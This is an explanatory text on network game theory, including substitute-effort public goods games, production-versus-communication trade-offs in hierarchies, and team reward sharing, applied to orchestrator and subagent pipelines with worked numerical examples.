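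| Agent | Effort in equilibrium | Best effort for the group | Shortfall | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff at the best efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Each leaf | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Moving from complements to substitutes reverses the ranking of agents by effort but not by shortfall. The hub falls furthest short in both cases because its work would benefit three others. An engineer who assumes that the least active agent has the largest shortfall will be right with substitutes but wrong with complements, where the hub is the most active agent. With substitutes, the leaves do slightly too much because they make up for information that the hub could have gathered once for all of them.

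The hub earns the highest payoff in equilibrium and would earn less at the efforts that are best for the group. Its incentive to exert effort barely changes with how much others need it. If each leaf's dependence on the hub rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the hub's dependence on the leaves stays the same, the hub's equilibrium effort rises from 0.45 to 0.49, while the hub effort that is best for the group rises from 1.29 to 3.04.

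The calculation assumes that all four agents want the same information, so it does not show that every orchestrator should do its subagents' searching. If the leaves work on separate questions, a search by the hub replaces little of what any one of them needs, and the links from the hub to the leaves are weak. An orchestrator that gathers nothing may then reflect a sensible division of labour.

### Walks that alternate in sign

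As long as every agent contributes something, equilibrium effort is a sum over walks through the network, as it was with complements, but walks of odd length now reduce the agent's effort. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* explains why. If a neighbour gathers more, the agent can gather less, so a walk of length one lowers the agent's effort. If the neighbour's neighbour gathers more, the neighbour gathers less and the agent has to make up for it, so a walk of length two raises the agent's effort.

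| Length of walk | Weight | Walks from the hub | Running total, hub | Walks from a leaf | Running total, leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.52 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −0.008 | 9 | 0.448 | 3 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 9 | 0.462 | 9 | 0.910 |

The same walks gave the hub its high effort in the 2006 game. Now the hub's three direct links lower its effort by 0.6 at the first step, and the longer walks add back very little of that.

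The alternation makes the effects of a change harder to guess from a diagram. In an example from the same paper, agents 1 and 2 depend on each other with weight 0.2, and agent 1 also depends on agent 3. When the weight of agent 1's link to agent 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, agent 1's effort falls from 0.63 to 0.42. Agent 2 has no link to agent 3, but its effort rises from 0.88 to 0.92 because it now gets less from agent 1. Agent 3 depends on nobody, so its effort stays at 1 even though its work has become more useful.

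In the one-way chain from A to B to C, substitutes of strength 0.2 give efforts of 1, 0.8 and 0.84. A now works hardest, because no upstream agent saves it any work. With complements, C worked hardest. Under the same benefit function as before, A falls short by 0.17 and B by 0.19, while C does 0.04 too much. As with complements, only the two agents whose work helps others fall short.

### Several equilibria from one network

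When $\delta = 1$, the star has two equilibria. Either the three leaves each gather 1 and the hub gathers nothing, or the hub gathers 1 and the leaves gather nothing. Both are specialised equilibria, in which some agents supply everything they want for themselves and their neighbours supply nothing. The contributors form a maximal independent set. No two contributors are linked, since one of them could then stop gathering, and every other agent is linked to at least one contributor, since otherwise it would have to start. Most networks contain several such sets, and each gives an equilibrium.

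Kundu (2021) extends this to several goods whose benefits add up, and finds that each good can have its own set of specialists. An agent that supplies no information about patents might therefore supply all the news.

The equilibria can differ a lot in total payoff. With the benefit function above, the total is 2.16 if the hub gathers one unit that serves everybody, but 1.74 if the leaves gather three units between them. Bramoullé and Kranton found more generally that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors are collectively linked to many others.

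The better equilibrium is fragile. Suppose the hub's contribution falls by 0.01. Each leaf adds 0.01 to make up for it, so the hub receives 0.03 from the leaves and cuts back by that much. The leaves then add 0.03 each, and this continues until the leaves do all the work. The worse equilibrium survives a small change like this, because the hub receives three times what it wants and has no reason to react if one leaf does a little less. The better one also disappears if $\delta$ is even slightly below 1, because each leaf then has to add to what it gets from the hub, and the hub responds by doing less.

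Agents in identical positions can also end up with different efforts. Bramoullé and colleagues give an example with four agents in a line and $\delta = 0.8$. In one equilibrium, the two end agents each gather 0.86 and the two middle agents each gather 0.17. In another, the efforts along the line are 1, 0, 0.56 and 0.56, and a third equilibrium is the mirror image of the second. Only the two asymmetric equilibria are stable, meaning that efforts return to them after a small disturbance. An operator who sees one middle agent contribute nothing and the other contribute 0.56 could look for a nonexistent difference in their prompts or models.

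Whether this can happen depends on the lowest eigenvalue of $G$, written $\lambda_{\min}(G)$. This number is negative, and its size measures how strongly the network amplifies the back-and-forth in which one agent's increase causes its neighbours to cut back and their neighbours to increase. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if

$$|\lambda_{\min}(G)| < \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

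The proof uses a single function of everyone's efforts,

$$P(x) = \sum_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{T}(I+\delta G)\,x ,$$

which each agent's best reply maximises with respect to that agent's own effort. Under the condition, $P$ has one peak and no other point at which every agent is content to stay. For the line of four, $\lambda_{\min}$ is about −1.62, so the equilibrium is certain to be unique when $\delta$ is below 0.62. When $|\lambda_{\min}(G)|$ is greater than $1/\delta$, every stable equilibrium has at least one agent that contributes nothing, even if all the agents are identical.

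For the star the limit is 0.58, the same as in the 2006 game, where efforts were complements and grew without bound past it. With substitutes, nobody gathers more than 1 and an equilibrium always exists, but past the limit there may be more than one. The star keeps its single equilibrium up to $\delta = 1$, so the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which is the same inequality when links are two-way. The two results are compatible because the newer condition guarantees a unique equilibrium whatever the agents' benefits and costs. Above 0.58, the star has only one equilibrium because all four agents want the same amount. If $\delta$ is 0.8 and the hub wants 1.5 units while each leaf wants 1, there is again an equilibrium in which the hub does everything and another in which the leaves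 do, but this time both are stable. An orchestrator that needs more information than its subagents do could plausibly be in this position.

### Who gathers information and who relies on others

Bramoullé and colleagues apply the game to research by firms that learn from one another, and cite field evidence of such substitution. Information spillovers reduced exploratory drilling in the oil and gas industry, and farmers in India free-rode on their neighbours' trials of new seeds during the Green Revolution.

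In their example, two towns have four firms each, and every firm learns from three others. In one version, each firm has a link to the other town. In the other, only two firms in each town do, and the remaining two have an extra local link instead. For $\delta$ between 1/3 and about 0.45, the version with more local links has a stable equilibrium in which every firm does some research. In the version with more distant links, the only stable outcome concentrates research in a few firms. Two teams of agents may therefore have fewer agents that investigate anything when more of their links run between the teams instead of within them.

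Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that overall welfare can be higher when some links in a network are missing, because a new link gives someone access to more information but weakens their incentive to gather it. The 2014 paper proves that adding a link never raises the highest total effort possible in equilibrium. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, find a similar effect over time when people learn from their own and their neighbours' successes. Learning from others crowds out people's own experiments, so total information falls as the network gets denser. Welfare rises with density at first because discoveries spread faster, then falls because people make too few of them.

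More links can also leave people with information that suits them less well. *Homophily and Specialization in Networks* (Allmis and Merlino, 2023) models people who want two kinds of information in different proportions and pay for each link they form. In one type of equilibrium, a few large contributors gather exactly what they would gather alone, and others link to them. In the other type, two large contributors with moderate tastes also rely on each other, and at least one of them gathers only one kind of information, leaving the second kind to the other contributor.

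When links become easier to form, welfare can fall. Suppose someone with moderate tastes gathers a balanced mix of information that similar people rely on. With easier links, that person may link to a specialist instead and stop contributing, so those who relied on them have to turn to specialists too. In a pipeline, a subagent that compares academic and commercial evidence might stop reading both kinds itself once it can easily read two specialists' summaries, although neither specialist selected material with the comparison in mind.

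Such a network can also waste effort through over-provision. *Why You Should Charge Your Friends for Borrowing Your Stuff* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version in which each person either buys a good or borrows it from a neighbour, and too many people buy. Suppose two hubs are linked to each other and each has nine leaves. If both hubs bought, two purchases would serve all twenty people. But each hub would rather borrow from the other, so at least one does not buy, and its nine leaves each have to buy their own. The best equilibrium therefore has ten purchases. Well-connected people are less likely to buy because they are likely to know someone who already has.

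As a remedy, Shin and colleagues propose that borrowers pay the owner a fee. In this example, a fee of just over a tenth of the price is enough to make buying worthwhile for both hubs. The equivalent failure among research agents would be nine subagents running the same search because their orchestrator did not run it. Anyone reading the logs would take this for duplicated work rather than under-sharing.

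### Classing a real exchange

We can tell which of the two games applies to an exchange in a pipeline by asking whether the finding makes the receiver's further work more valuable or makes it unnecessary.

An interface specification makes further work more valuable. Suppose one agent writes the server for a booking service and another writes the web pages that send requests to it. Without a specification, the second agent has to guess the names and formats the server expects, and perhaps four in ten of its functions work when the parts are joined, compared with nine in ten when it has the specification. The specification makes each function worth more than twice as much, so the second agent has more reason to write them. The two agents' efforts are complements, so the 2006 game is the better guide.

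When one agent has already run a search, another agent doesn't need to repeat it. Suppose the patent agent would need ten searches to list a company's filings, and the industry agent sends it the results of eight, so only two are left to run. The agents' efforts are then substitutes with $\delta = 0.8$. If the patent agent does not trust the results and repeats half of the eight searches, $\delta$ is effectively 0.4. How much work a finding replaces therefore depends on both what it contains and whether the receiver can rely on it.

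Many exchanges of information both replace some of the recipient's work and make the rest more valuable. Suppose an agent has ten steps to repair a crashing program, and would normally spend six finding the fault and four fixing and testing it. Another agent reports which function causes the crash. The first agent no longer needs to search, and its work on the repair is more valuable because that work is now certain to be in the right place, so it spends all ten steps on fixing and testing. Its total effort has not changed, so a model with one effort variable per agent would set the strength of the link between the two agents to zero, even though the report changed how the first agent used six of its ten steps.

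The test therefore has to measure the value of further work on a particular activity, because total effort is a poor proxy for it. An operator can do this by running the receiver four times from the same saved state, once for each combination of message or no message and small or larger budget for that activity. The message is a complement to the activity if the extra budget improves the result more with the message than without it, and a substitute if the extra budget improves the result less. In the crash example, the report would make extra search steps less valuable and extra repair steps more valuable, so it needs two links with opposite signs, one for each activity.

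## Models in which agents split effort between producing and informing

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Production-Management Effort Distribution in Organizational Networks* (Nath and Narayanaswamy, 2013) models organisations whose members both do tasks and explain them to others. Production effort and communication effort come out of one budget.

### Information flows down a tree and rewards flow up

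The agents form a tree, like an orchestrator with subagents that may have subagents of their own. Each agent $i$ has one unit of effort. It spends $x_i$ on production and the rest, $1-x_i$, on communication, which raises the productivity of every agent below it. Agent $j$'s productivity is

$$p_j=\prod_{k\text{ above }j}e^{-\beta x_k},$$

and the agent at the top has a productivity of 1. If $\beta$ is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08, an agent that only produces leaves those below it one-eighth as productive as they could be. If it spends half its effort on communication, they reach 35%. Nath and Narayanaswamy describe a high $\beta$ as poor communication. But an agent that only communicates leaves those below it fully productive at any $\beta$, so the parameter really measures how much they lose when it works on its own task instead.

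Agent $j$'s output is $p_jx_j$. It keeps part of this and passes shares up to the agents above it, and all the parts add up to at most the whole. The number $h_{ij}$ is the share that agent $i$ receives, divided by the share that agent $j$ keeps. For example, if a subagent passes up 10% and keeps 90%, $h_{ij}$ is about 0.11. Agent $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i=p_i\Bigl(x_i-\tfrac12x_i^2-\tfrac b2(1-x_i)^2\Bigr)+\sum_{j\text{ below }i}h_{ij}\,p_jx_j ,$$

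where $b$ is the cost of communication relative to that of production.

A little more production raises the agent's direct payoff by $p_i(1+b)(1-x_i)$ per unit. It also makes everyone below less productive, which costs the agent $\beta\sum_j h_{ij}p_jx_j$ in lost shares. Setting the two equal gives the first-order condition

$$1-x_i=\frac{\beta}{1+b}\sum_{j\text{ below }i}h_{ij}\,\frac{p_j}{p_i}\,x_j .$$

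The left side is the agent's communication effort. If the right side is greater than 1 even when the agent produces nothing, the formula sets $x_i$ to 0. The ratio $p_j/p_i$ depends only on the efforts of agent $i$ and the agents between it and $j$, so agents higher up the tree do not affect how agent $i$ splits its effort. An agent with nobody below it only produces. We can therefore work out the equilibrium from the bottom of the tree upwards.

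Nath and Narayanaswamy compare their model with the 2006 network game, which has a similar payoff function. Their agents choose how much effort to put into production and into communication, and communication has its own cost. An agent's communication is a complement to the production of those below it. They treat the agents' production efforts as substitutes. When a subagent produces more, the orchestrator's share of that output is worth more, so the orchestrator communicates more and produces less. The payoff is also not concave, so it can have more than one peak as an agent varies its effort. In the 2006 game, each agent's payoff has a single peak, so its first-order condition always gives the best reply.

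### One orchestrator and eight subagents

Suppose an orchestrator has eight subagents with no agents below them, $\beta$ is $\ln 8$, communication costs nothing and subagents pass no shares up. The subagents only produce. If the orchestrator's production effort is $x$, the team's total output is $x+8e^{-\beta x}$. This is 8 if the orchestrator only communicates and 2 if it only produces. Any mixture gives less than 8, because output is convex in $x$ and so is highest at one end.

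Without shares, the orchestrator gains nothing from the subagents' output, so in equilibrium it spends all its effort producing and the team's output is 2. Nath and Narayanaswamy measure the loss by the price of anarchy, the best output divided by the equilibrium output, which is 4 here. If $m$ subagents share an orchestrator and $\beta$ is $\ln m$, the price of anarchy is $m/2$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

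Output doesn't include the cost of effort, but total payoff is also higher when the orchestrator only communicates (4) than when it only produces (1). The orchestrator's own payoff is 0 if it only communicates and 0.5 if it only produces, so its under-communication is free-riding in the strict sense.

### Solutions that are not best replies

With shares, the first-order condition needs a second check. It finds the points where the agent's payoff is level, and such a point can be a trough instead of a peak. To tell which it is, we need the second derivative of the payoff, which, divided by $p_i$, is

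$$-(1+b)+\beta^2\sum_{j\text{ below }i}h_{ij}\,\frac{p_j}{p_i}\,x_j .$$

No productivity ratio or effort exceeds 1, so this is negative everywhere if $\beta^2$ times the agent's total share is less than $1+b$. Nath and Narayanaswamy prove that the equilibrium is unique under the same condition, which they write as

$$\beta<\sqrt{\frac{1+b}{h_{\max}}},$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the largest total share that any agent receives. Below this bound, every payoff has one peak and the formula is safe. Above it, a solution may not be a best reply.

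They also claim that the bound is tight, meaning that a second equilibrium can appear as soon as $\beta$ reaches it. Their example has one agent above two others, with $\beta=2$, $b=0$ and a share of 0.25 from each, so the total share is 0.5. The first-order condition for the top agent is $1-x_1=e^{-2x_1}$, which has the solutions 0 and about 0.797. Nath and Narayanaswamy count both as equilibria. But the agent's payoff is

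$$x_1-\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12e^{-2x_1},$$

which is 0.50 at $x_1=0$ and about 0.58 at $x_1=0.797$. Even an agent that only produced would get 0.57. Full communication is therefore the worst choice available to the agent, and the example has only one equilibrium.

The example also uses the wrong bound. Nath and Narayanaswamy set $h_{\max}$ to 0.25, but by their own definition it is the sum of the two shares, 0.5. The bound is then $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, instead of 2. The example therefore lies well outside the bound and still has a unique equilibrium, so it does not show that the bound is tight. *Productive Output in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing* (Nath and Narayanaswamy, 2014) contains the same example and the same error.

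In a tree, the equilibrium is almost always unique, whatever $\beta$ is. The agents at the bottom only produce, and each agent above them chooses a best reply to the agents below it, so a second equilibrium requires an exact tie between two best replies. In the three-agent example, a tie occurs only at a total share of about 0.604, but the bound guarantees uniqueness only below 0.25. The two numbers converge as $\beta$ falls towards 1, so the bound is nearly exact when $\beta$ is close to 1 and much too strict when $\beta$ is higher.

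The error matters more in networks with loops, where we can't work upwards from the bottom. Nath and Narayanaswamy prove that an equilibrium exists in these networks by showing that the first-order condition has a solution, but a solution does not guarantee that every agent is playing its best reply.

### How large a share the orchestrator needs

In the nine-agent case, let $s$ be the orchestrator's total share, the sum of the eight values of $h$. Its payoff from production effort $x$ is $x-x^2/2+se^{-\beta x}$, which equals $s$ if it only communicates. Full communication satisfies the formula when $s$ is at least $1/\beta$, or about 0.481. At $s=0.5$, however, the orchestrator gets 0.50 from full communication and 0.57 from a production effort of 0.81.

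Full communication is a best reply only if no other effort pays more, which requires

$$s\;\ge\;\max_{0<x\le1}\frac{x-\tfrac12x^2}{1-e^{-\beta x}}\;\approx\;0.594 .$$

The most tempting alternative is a production effort of about 0.73. The table gives the orchestrator's true best reply at several total shares.

| Total share | Production effort | Communication effort | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|
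| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.231 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 2.30 |
| 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

To reach the required total of 0.594, each subagent needs to pass only about 7% of its output up to the orchestrator. If communicating costs the orchestrator as much as producing does ($b=1$), the required total doubles and each subagent's share rises to about 13%.

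A designer could easily miss this solution, because output barely changes as the total share rises, and then jumps. Someone who tried total shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 would probably conclude that sharing rewards has little effect. Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, found a similar all-or-nothing pattern when an employer designs pay for workers who can help one another. The employer wants either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork.

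The jump also means that an agent's final split of effort can depend on where it started. Between total shares of about 0.481 and 0.681, the orchestrator's payoff has two peaks, one at full communication and one at high production. An orchestrator that starts out producing and adjusts its effort in small steps will stop at the production peak, even at shares above 0.594, where full communication would give it a higher payoff. One that starts out communicating will keep communicating, even when producing would give it a higher payoff.

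This limits how far we can apply general results on incentive pay. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) studies teams in which one member's action changes the others' returns to effort. It finds that the best contracts depend on both each member's direct effect on the team and the responses that member induces in others. Its main result, a balance condition across everyone who receives incentive pay, applies when the binding constraints are local, meaning that the tempting alternatives are small changes in effort. But at a total share of 0.594, the orchestrator's tempting alternative is to move almost three-quarters of its effort to production.

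### Why the limit at β = 1 is not about incentives

Nath and Narayanaswamy prove that in balanced trees, where every agent above the bottom level has the same number of direct subagents, the right shares bring the price of anarchy down to 1 if $\beta$ is at most 1. For higher $\beta$, they give only an upper bound on the loss. They conclude that rewards can achieve the best output when communication is good, but no longer can when communication worsens.

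The flat case with free communication shows where the limit comes from. When $\beta$ is at most 1, the orchestrator chooses full communication once its total share reaches $1/\beta$. Nath and Narayanaswamy cap total shares at $1/\beta^2$ to guarantee a unique equilibrium. This cap is at least $1/\beta$ exactly when $\beta$ is at most 1.

At $\beta=\ln8$, the cap is about 0.231. The best output under the cap is 2.09, so the price of anarchy falls only from 4 to about 3.8. A total share of 0.60, which the cap rules out, is enough for the full output of 8 and keeps the equilibrium unique.

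More generally, when communication is free and $\beta$ is at least 1, a total share of 1 always makes full communication the orchestrator's best reply. The same argument applies at each level of deeper balanced trees with at least two branches at each split, if every agent above the bottom level receives a total share of 1 in the output of the bottom agents below it. The loss at high $\beta$ therefore comes from the cap on shares, not from a failure of incentives.

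### Help that lowers colleagues' costs

Other models treat information as help that makes a colleague's work easier. In *Optimal compensation schemes in organizations with interpersonal networks* (Shi, 2024), agents first decide how much to help each neighbour and then how hard to work themselves. If an agent receives total help $r$, each unit of its own effort lowers its payoff by $(\theta+r)^{-k}$, where $\theta$ is its ability and $k$ is the strength of help. Giving help also lowers the agent's payoff, by an amount that rises with the square of the total it gives. Everyone's own effort goes into one team product, and each agent receives a fixed share of it.

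The assumption that only neighbours can help one another has some experimental support. In *Social networks and organizational helping behavior*, Erkut and Reuben found that people were more likely to help those they were connected to.

The first small amount of help is almost no burden to the agent giving it, so in any equilibrium with some output, every agent that has a neighbour and a share of the team's output gives some help. Each agent helps only the neighbours that receive the least help. If two agents help the same neighbour, the total help each gives is proportional to its share. In a star network with equal shares, these conditions imply that the hub gives more help in total than any leaf, but each leaf receives less than the hub.

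Who helps whom may still be arbitrary. In a ring, agents can all help clockwise or all help counterclockwise, with the same efforts and payoffs. An agent that sends nothing to one neighbour may therefore be doing its full share by helping the other.

Shi asks how to divide the output so that the team produces the most. Central agents need an incentive to help their many neighbours, while peripheral agents need one to work hard despite receiving less help. Shi concludes that equal shares are best when help is weak, and that the agent at the centre of a star should get a larger share when help is strong enough. For a line of four agents, Shi reports that the best shares are 25% each at $k=6$, and about 43% for each middle agent and 7% for each end agent at $k=16$.

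The second result has the same kind of problem as the three-agent example. With the parameters Shi uses for the line, the proof that an equilibrium exists applies only when $k$ is below 6. At $k = 16$, the benefit of helping a neighbour eventually grows faster than the cost, so an agent would want to help without limit, and the first-order solution is not its best reply. The case for paying central agents more is plausible, but these numbers do not support it.

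Shi's agents do not have to choose between helping and working, which is the more important difference for a pipeline. The two efforts have separate costs and separate limits, and Shi sets the limits high enough that no agent reaches them. Shi explains that the model would otherwise be very hard to solve, and leaves the sharing of information to future research. Nath and Narayanaswamy's model is closer to the case of an agent with a fixed number of tokens.

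### Which agents under-communicate

Nath and Narayanaswamy's model predicts that a team loses most from under-communication by agents that have both many dependants and a small total share in those dependants' output. Suppose $\beta=\ln8$ and each subagent gives the orchestrator a share of 0.05. With 11 subagents, the total share is 0.55, so the orchestrator spends only 0.23 of its effort on communication and the team produces 3.0 of a possible 11. With 12 subagents, the total share is 0.60 and the team produces the full 12. Adding dependants therefore increases the loss when an agent under-communicates, but if each one also gives the agent a share, the total eventually becomes large enough that the agent no longer has a reason to under-communicate.

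By this measure, an agent with a single dependant should not communicate at all. The pair's output is 1.125 if the agent only produces and 1 if it only communicates. A large enough share would therefore make it communicate too much. This follows from counting every agent's output equally, as a final product, which suits a sales team better than a pipeline where one agent's sources matter only through the report another agent writes.

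A ranking by Bonacich centrality can look quite different. Suppose an orchestrator has two team leads, A with six workers and B with two. Each worker gives its lead a share of 0.1, and nobody gives the orchestrator anything. Again $\beta$ is $\ln8$ and communication is free. The centralities in the table treat every link as two-way and weight each step by 0.2.

| Agent | Agents below it | Total share | Bonacich centrality | Communication effort in equilibrium | Best communication effort | Team output if only this agent moves to its best |
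|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 10 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 | 1 | 7.22 |
| Lead A | 6 | 0.6 | 3.44 | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Lead B | 2 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 0.06 | 1 | 2.00 |

The team's output in equilibrium is 1.90, out of a possible 8. Lead A is the most central agent and the only one of the three that communicates as much as it should. The orchestrator and lead B have almost the same shortfall in effort, but correcting the orchestrator's shortfall adds more than fifty times as much output as correcting lead B's. If the workers also benefited the orchestrator, its behaviour would change completely, even though the centralities would stay the same.

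The two rankings agree when $\beta$ is small and rewards follow the same paths as information, shrinking by a constant factor at each level. Suppose each agent receives a share $a$ from each agent one level below it, $a^2$ from each agent two levels below, and so on. Its total share is then its Bonacich centrality minus 1, counting only walks down the tree and weighting each step by $a$. Because $\beta$ is small, communication effort is roughly proportional to total share, so the most central agent communicates most.

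Some other models with two kinds of effort keep a closer link to centrality. In *Multiple Activities in Networks*, Chen, Zenou and Zhou (2018) studied quadratic games in which each person has two interdependent activities, and found that equilibrium efforts follow formulas similar to those for one activity. Best replies in these games are linear, so they do not jump as the orchestrator's does. *Communication and influence* (Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat, 2015) models agents who put effort into both speaking and listening before they make decisions, so a message can fail because the receiver puts in too little. In a pipeline, the same loss of information could therefore come from an orchestrator that writes too little or from subagents that use too few tokens to read.

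## What a shared reward does to the incentive to share

In Nath and Narayanaswamy's model, the orchestrator keeps its own output and receives only part of its subagents' output. Many pipelines instead produce a single result, such as one research report with one score. An agent's gain from helping the others then depends on how the developers turn that score into rewards. They can divide the score among the agents, so that the shares add up to at most the whole, or give every agent the full score.

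### Dividing one output

Economists mostly study how to divide a reward, because a firm has only one profit to hand out. The economist Bengt Holmström explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) that a single worker who does not mind risk works efficiently if they keep every extra unit of output. For a team to work efficiently, every member would have to keep every extra unit, and Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of dividing the output achieves this efficiency.

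The theorem applies when rewards can depend only on what the team produces, because nobody can observe how hard each member works. More effort must also raise output and be a burden to the member. The short argument is that a member works efficiently only if its reward rises by one unit for each extra unit of output, and this can't hold for everyone when the rewards must add up to the output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, notes that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and gives a proof that also covers rules with jumps.

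Suppose four agents work at the efficient level, and one reduces its effort just enough to lower output by one small unit. At the efficient level, the effort behind the last unit of output is worth as much as the unit itself, so the agent saves effort worth about one unit of output. To deter this, the agent's reward has to fall by at least that much. But any of the four could have caused the same drop, and nobody knows which one did. Each agent's reward therefore has to fall by about one unit, although there is only one unit less to hand out in total.

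Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023), in *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, study a divided reward on a network. In a simple version of their model, the team produces

$$Y=\sum_i x_i+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,x_ix_j ,$$

where $G_{ij}$ is 1 if the efforts of agents $i$ and $j$ are complements and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect. The factor of one half is there because the sum counts each pair twice. Effort costs an agent $\tfrac12x_i^2$, and agent $i$ receives a share $s_i$ of the output, so its payoff is $s_iY-\tfrac12x_i^2$. One more unit of effort raises $Y$ by $1+\beta\sum_jG_{ij}x_j$, of which the agent gets the fraction $s_i$, and costs it $x_i$. It therefore chooses

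$$x_i=s_i\Bigl(1+\beta\sum_jG_{ij}x_j\Bigr).$$

A planner who wants the highest output minus everyone's costs would choose

$$x_i=1+\beta\sum_jG_{ij}x_j .$$

In the star with a hub and three leaves, with $\beta=0.2$ and a quarter of the output for each agent, the hub's effort is 0.29 and each leaf's is 0.26. The efficient efforts are 1.82 and 1.36, the same as the self-interested efforts in the 2006 game. The best efforts for the group in that game were higher, at 4.23 and 2.69, because both agents on a link received its benefit, whereas here each link adds to the single output once.

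The hub again has the largest shortfall, but all four agents fall short by more than 80%, and their positions in the network explain little of this. Splitting the reward equally cuts each agent's direct return to effort to a quarter and weakens its response to the other agents' efforts. Effort is still proportional to Bonacich centrality, but each step of a walk has a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.2. The hub therefore works only 10% more than a leaf, compared with 33% more at the efficient efforts. In a large team with an evenly divided reward, we should expect almost every agent to contribute too little, with only small differences between central and peripheral agents.

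A scheme can avoid this if it sometimes pays out less than the team produces. Border's example pays each member a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. In the star, the efficient output is 7.40, and the efforts cost the hub 1.65 and each leaf 0.93. Payments of 2.5 to the hub and 1.5 to each leaf would cover these costs, and no agent would want to work less if the others did their part. But if nobody else works, an agent would have to produce all 7.40 by itself to earn anything, so it is also an equilibrium for nobody to work.

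Measuring more dimensions of output can also help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, efficient schemes that pay out exactly what the team produces generally exist if output has enough separately measured dimensions. The number of dimensions must exceed the total number of effort choices divided by one less than the number of agents. Four agents who each choose one kind of effort would need two measures. If each agent chooses both production and communication effort, the team would need three, perhaps accuracy, coverage and sourcing.

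Whether a shared reward can bring about efficient effort also depends on the members' attitude to risk and the order in which they act. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that if members dislike risk, efficient effort can be achieved without discarding any output by using a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. *Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams* (Kirstein and Cooter, 2006) cites an efficient sharing rule by Strausz for teams whose members act one after another, as agents in many pipelines do.

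### Choosing the shares

A designer who has to divide the reward can still choose how much each agent gets. Dasaratha and colleagues found that the shares that lead to the highest output satisfy a condition they call balanced neighbourhood equity: the sum of an agent's neighbours' shares, weighted by the strength of the links, is the same for every agent that receives a share. Each of these agents also puts in effort in proportion to its own share.

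In the star, the hub's share must therefore equal the leaves' combined share, so the hub gets half. Output doesn't depend on how the leaves divide the other half.

| Reward | Hub's effort | Leaves' efforts | Output | Output minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter to each agent | 0.29 | 0.26 each | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Half to the hub, a sixth to each leaf | 0.56 | 0.19 each | 1.17 | 0.97 |
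| Half to the hub, half to one leaf | 0.56 | 0.56, 0 and 0 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Efficient efforts | 1.82 | 1.36 each | 7.40 | 2.95 |

The reward shares that maximise output raise it by only about 4% over equal shares, and they lower the total after costs. They give half the reward to the hub and half to one leaf, so the other two leaves get nothing and their best response is to do nothing. Anyone who studied this team's logs for under-sharing would blame those two agents, even though the designer had chosen these shares to maximise output.

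Dasaratha and colleagues also prove that, under the best division of the reward, the agents who receive a share form a tight-knit group, meaning that any two members either have a direct link or share a neighbour within the group. When all links are equally strong, it is always optimal to divide the reward equally among the largest set of agents who are all linked to one another. Including other agents never raises output, because it dilutes the incentives of those in the set, and the added links can at best make up for that loss, as they do in the star.

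The best division of a single reward can contradict the rankings from the 2006 game. In the example with eleven players, the bridge between the two groups of five is the key player when effects are strong, but the best division gives a fifth of the reward to each member of one group and nothing to the bridge or the other group.

An agent's share can also fall when one of its links gets stronger. Suppose the link between agents 1 and 2 has a strength of 1, and the link between agents 1 and 3 has a strength of 0.8. If the link between agents 2 and 3 has a strength of 0.2, the best division gives agents 1 and 2 half each. If that link strengthens to 0.4, agent 3 becomes worth including, and the best division becomes 45% for agent 1, 39% for agent 2 and 16% for agent 3. By contrast, a stronger link never lowers an agent's Bonacich centrality.

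*Incentive Design with Spillovers*, a later paper by the same economists, covers many more ways efforts can combine. Under the best contract, the product of three quantities is the same for every agent who receives incentive pay: how much the agent's effort adds directly to the team's performance, how much a stronger incentive for that agent raises performance once the others have responded, and how readily the agent responds to pay. In one example, two agents are twice as productive on their own as the other two but only half as good at making others productive. When these spillovers are close to zero, the best contract pays the productive pair about sixteen times as much as the helpful pair. As spillovers strengthen, the payments become equal, and then the helpful pair earns much more.

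A single pay rule is unlikely to fit every network, though. Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila (2024) study the best linear incentive contracts, in which pay rises at a constant rate with output, for workers who affect one another through a network. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* calls this the closest existing work to its own but reaches quite different results.

### Copying one reward

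Now suppose that every agent receives all of $Y$. Its payoff is $Y-\tfrac12x_i^2$, so $s_i$ is 1 and the agent's condition becomes

$$x_i=1+\beta\sum_jG_{ij}x_j ,$$

which is the planner's condition. The hub chooses 1.82 and each leaf 1.36, and the free-riding gap disappears.

With a shared reward, no agent can gain by being the only one to depart from the efficient efforts, whatever the network and whether or not efforts are complements. If one agent changes its effort while the others keep theirs, its payoff changes by the change in output minus the change in its own cost. The group's total changes by the same amount, and at the efficient efforts no change can raise that total. This holds only if the group's total counts the output once. Giving four agents the same score does not make their report four times as good, so we can't add up the agents' payoffs as we did for the 2006 game.

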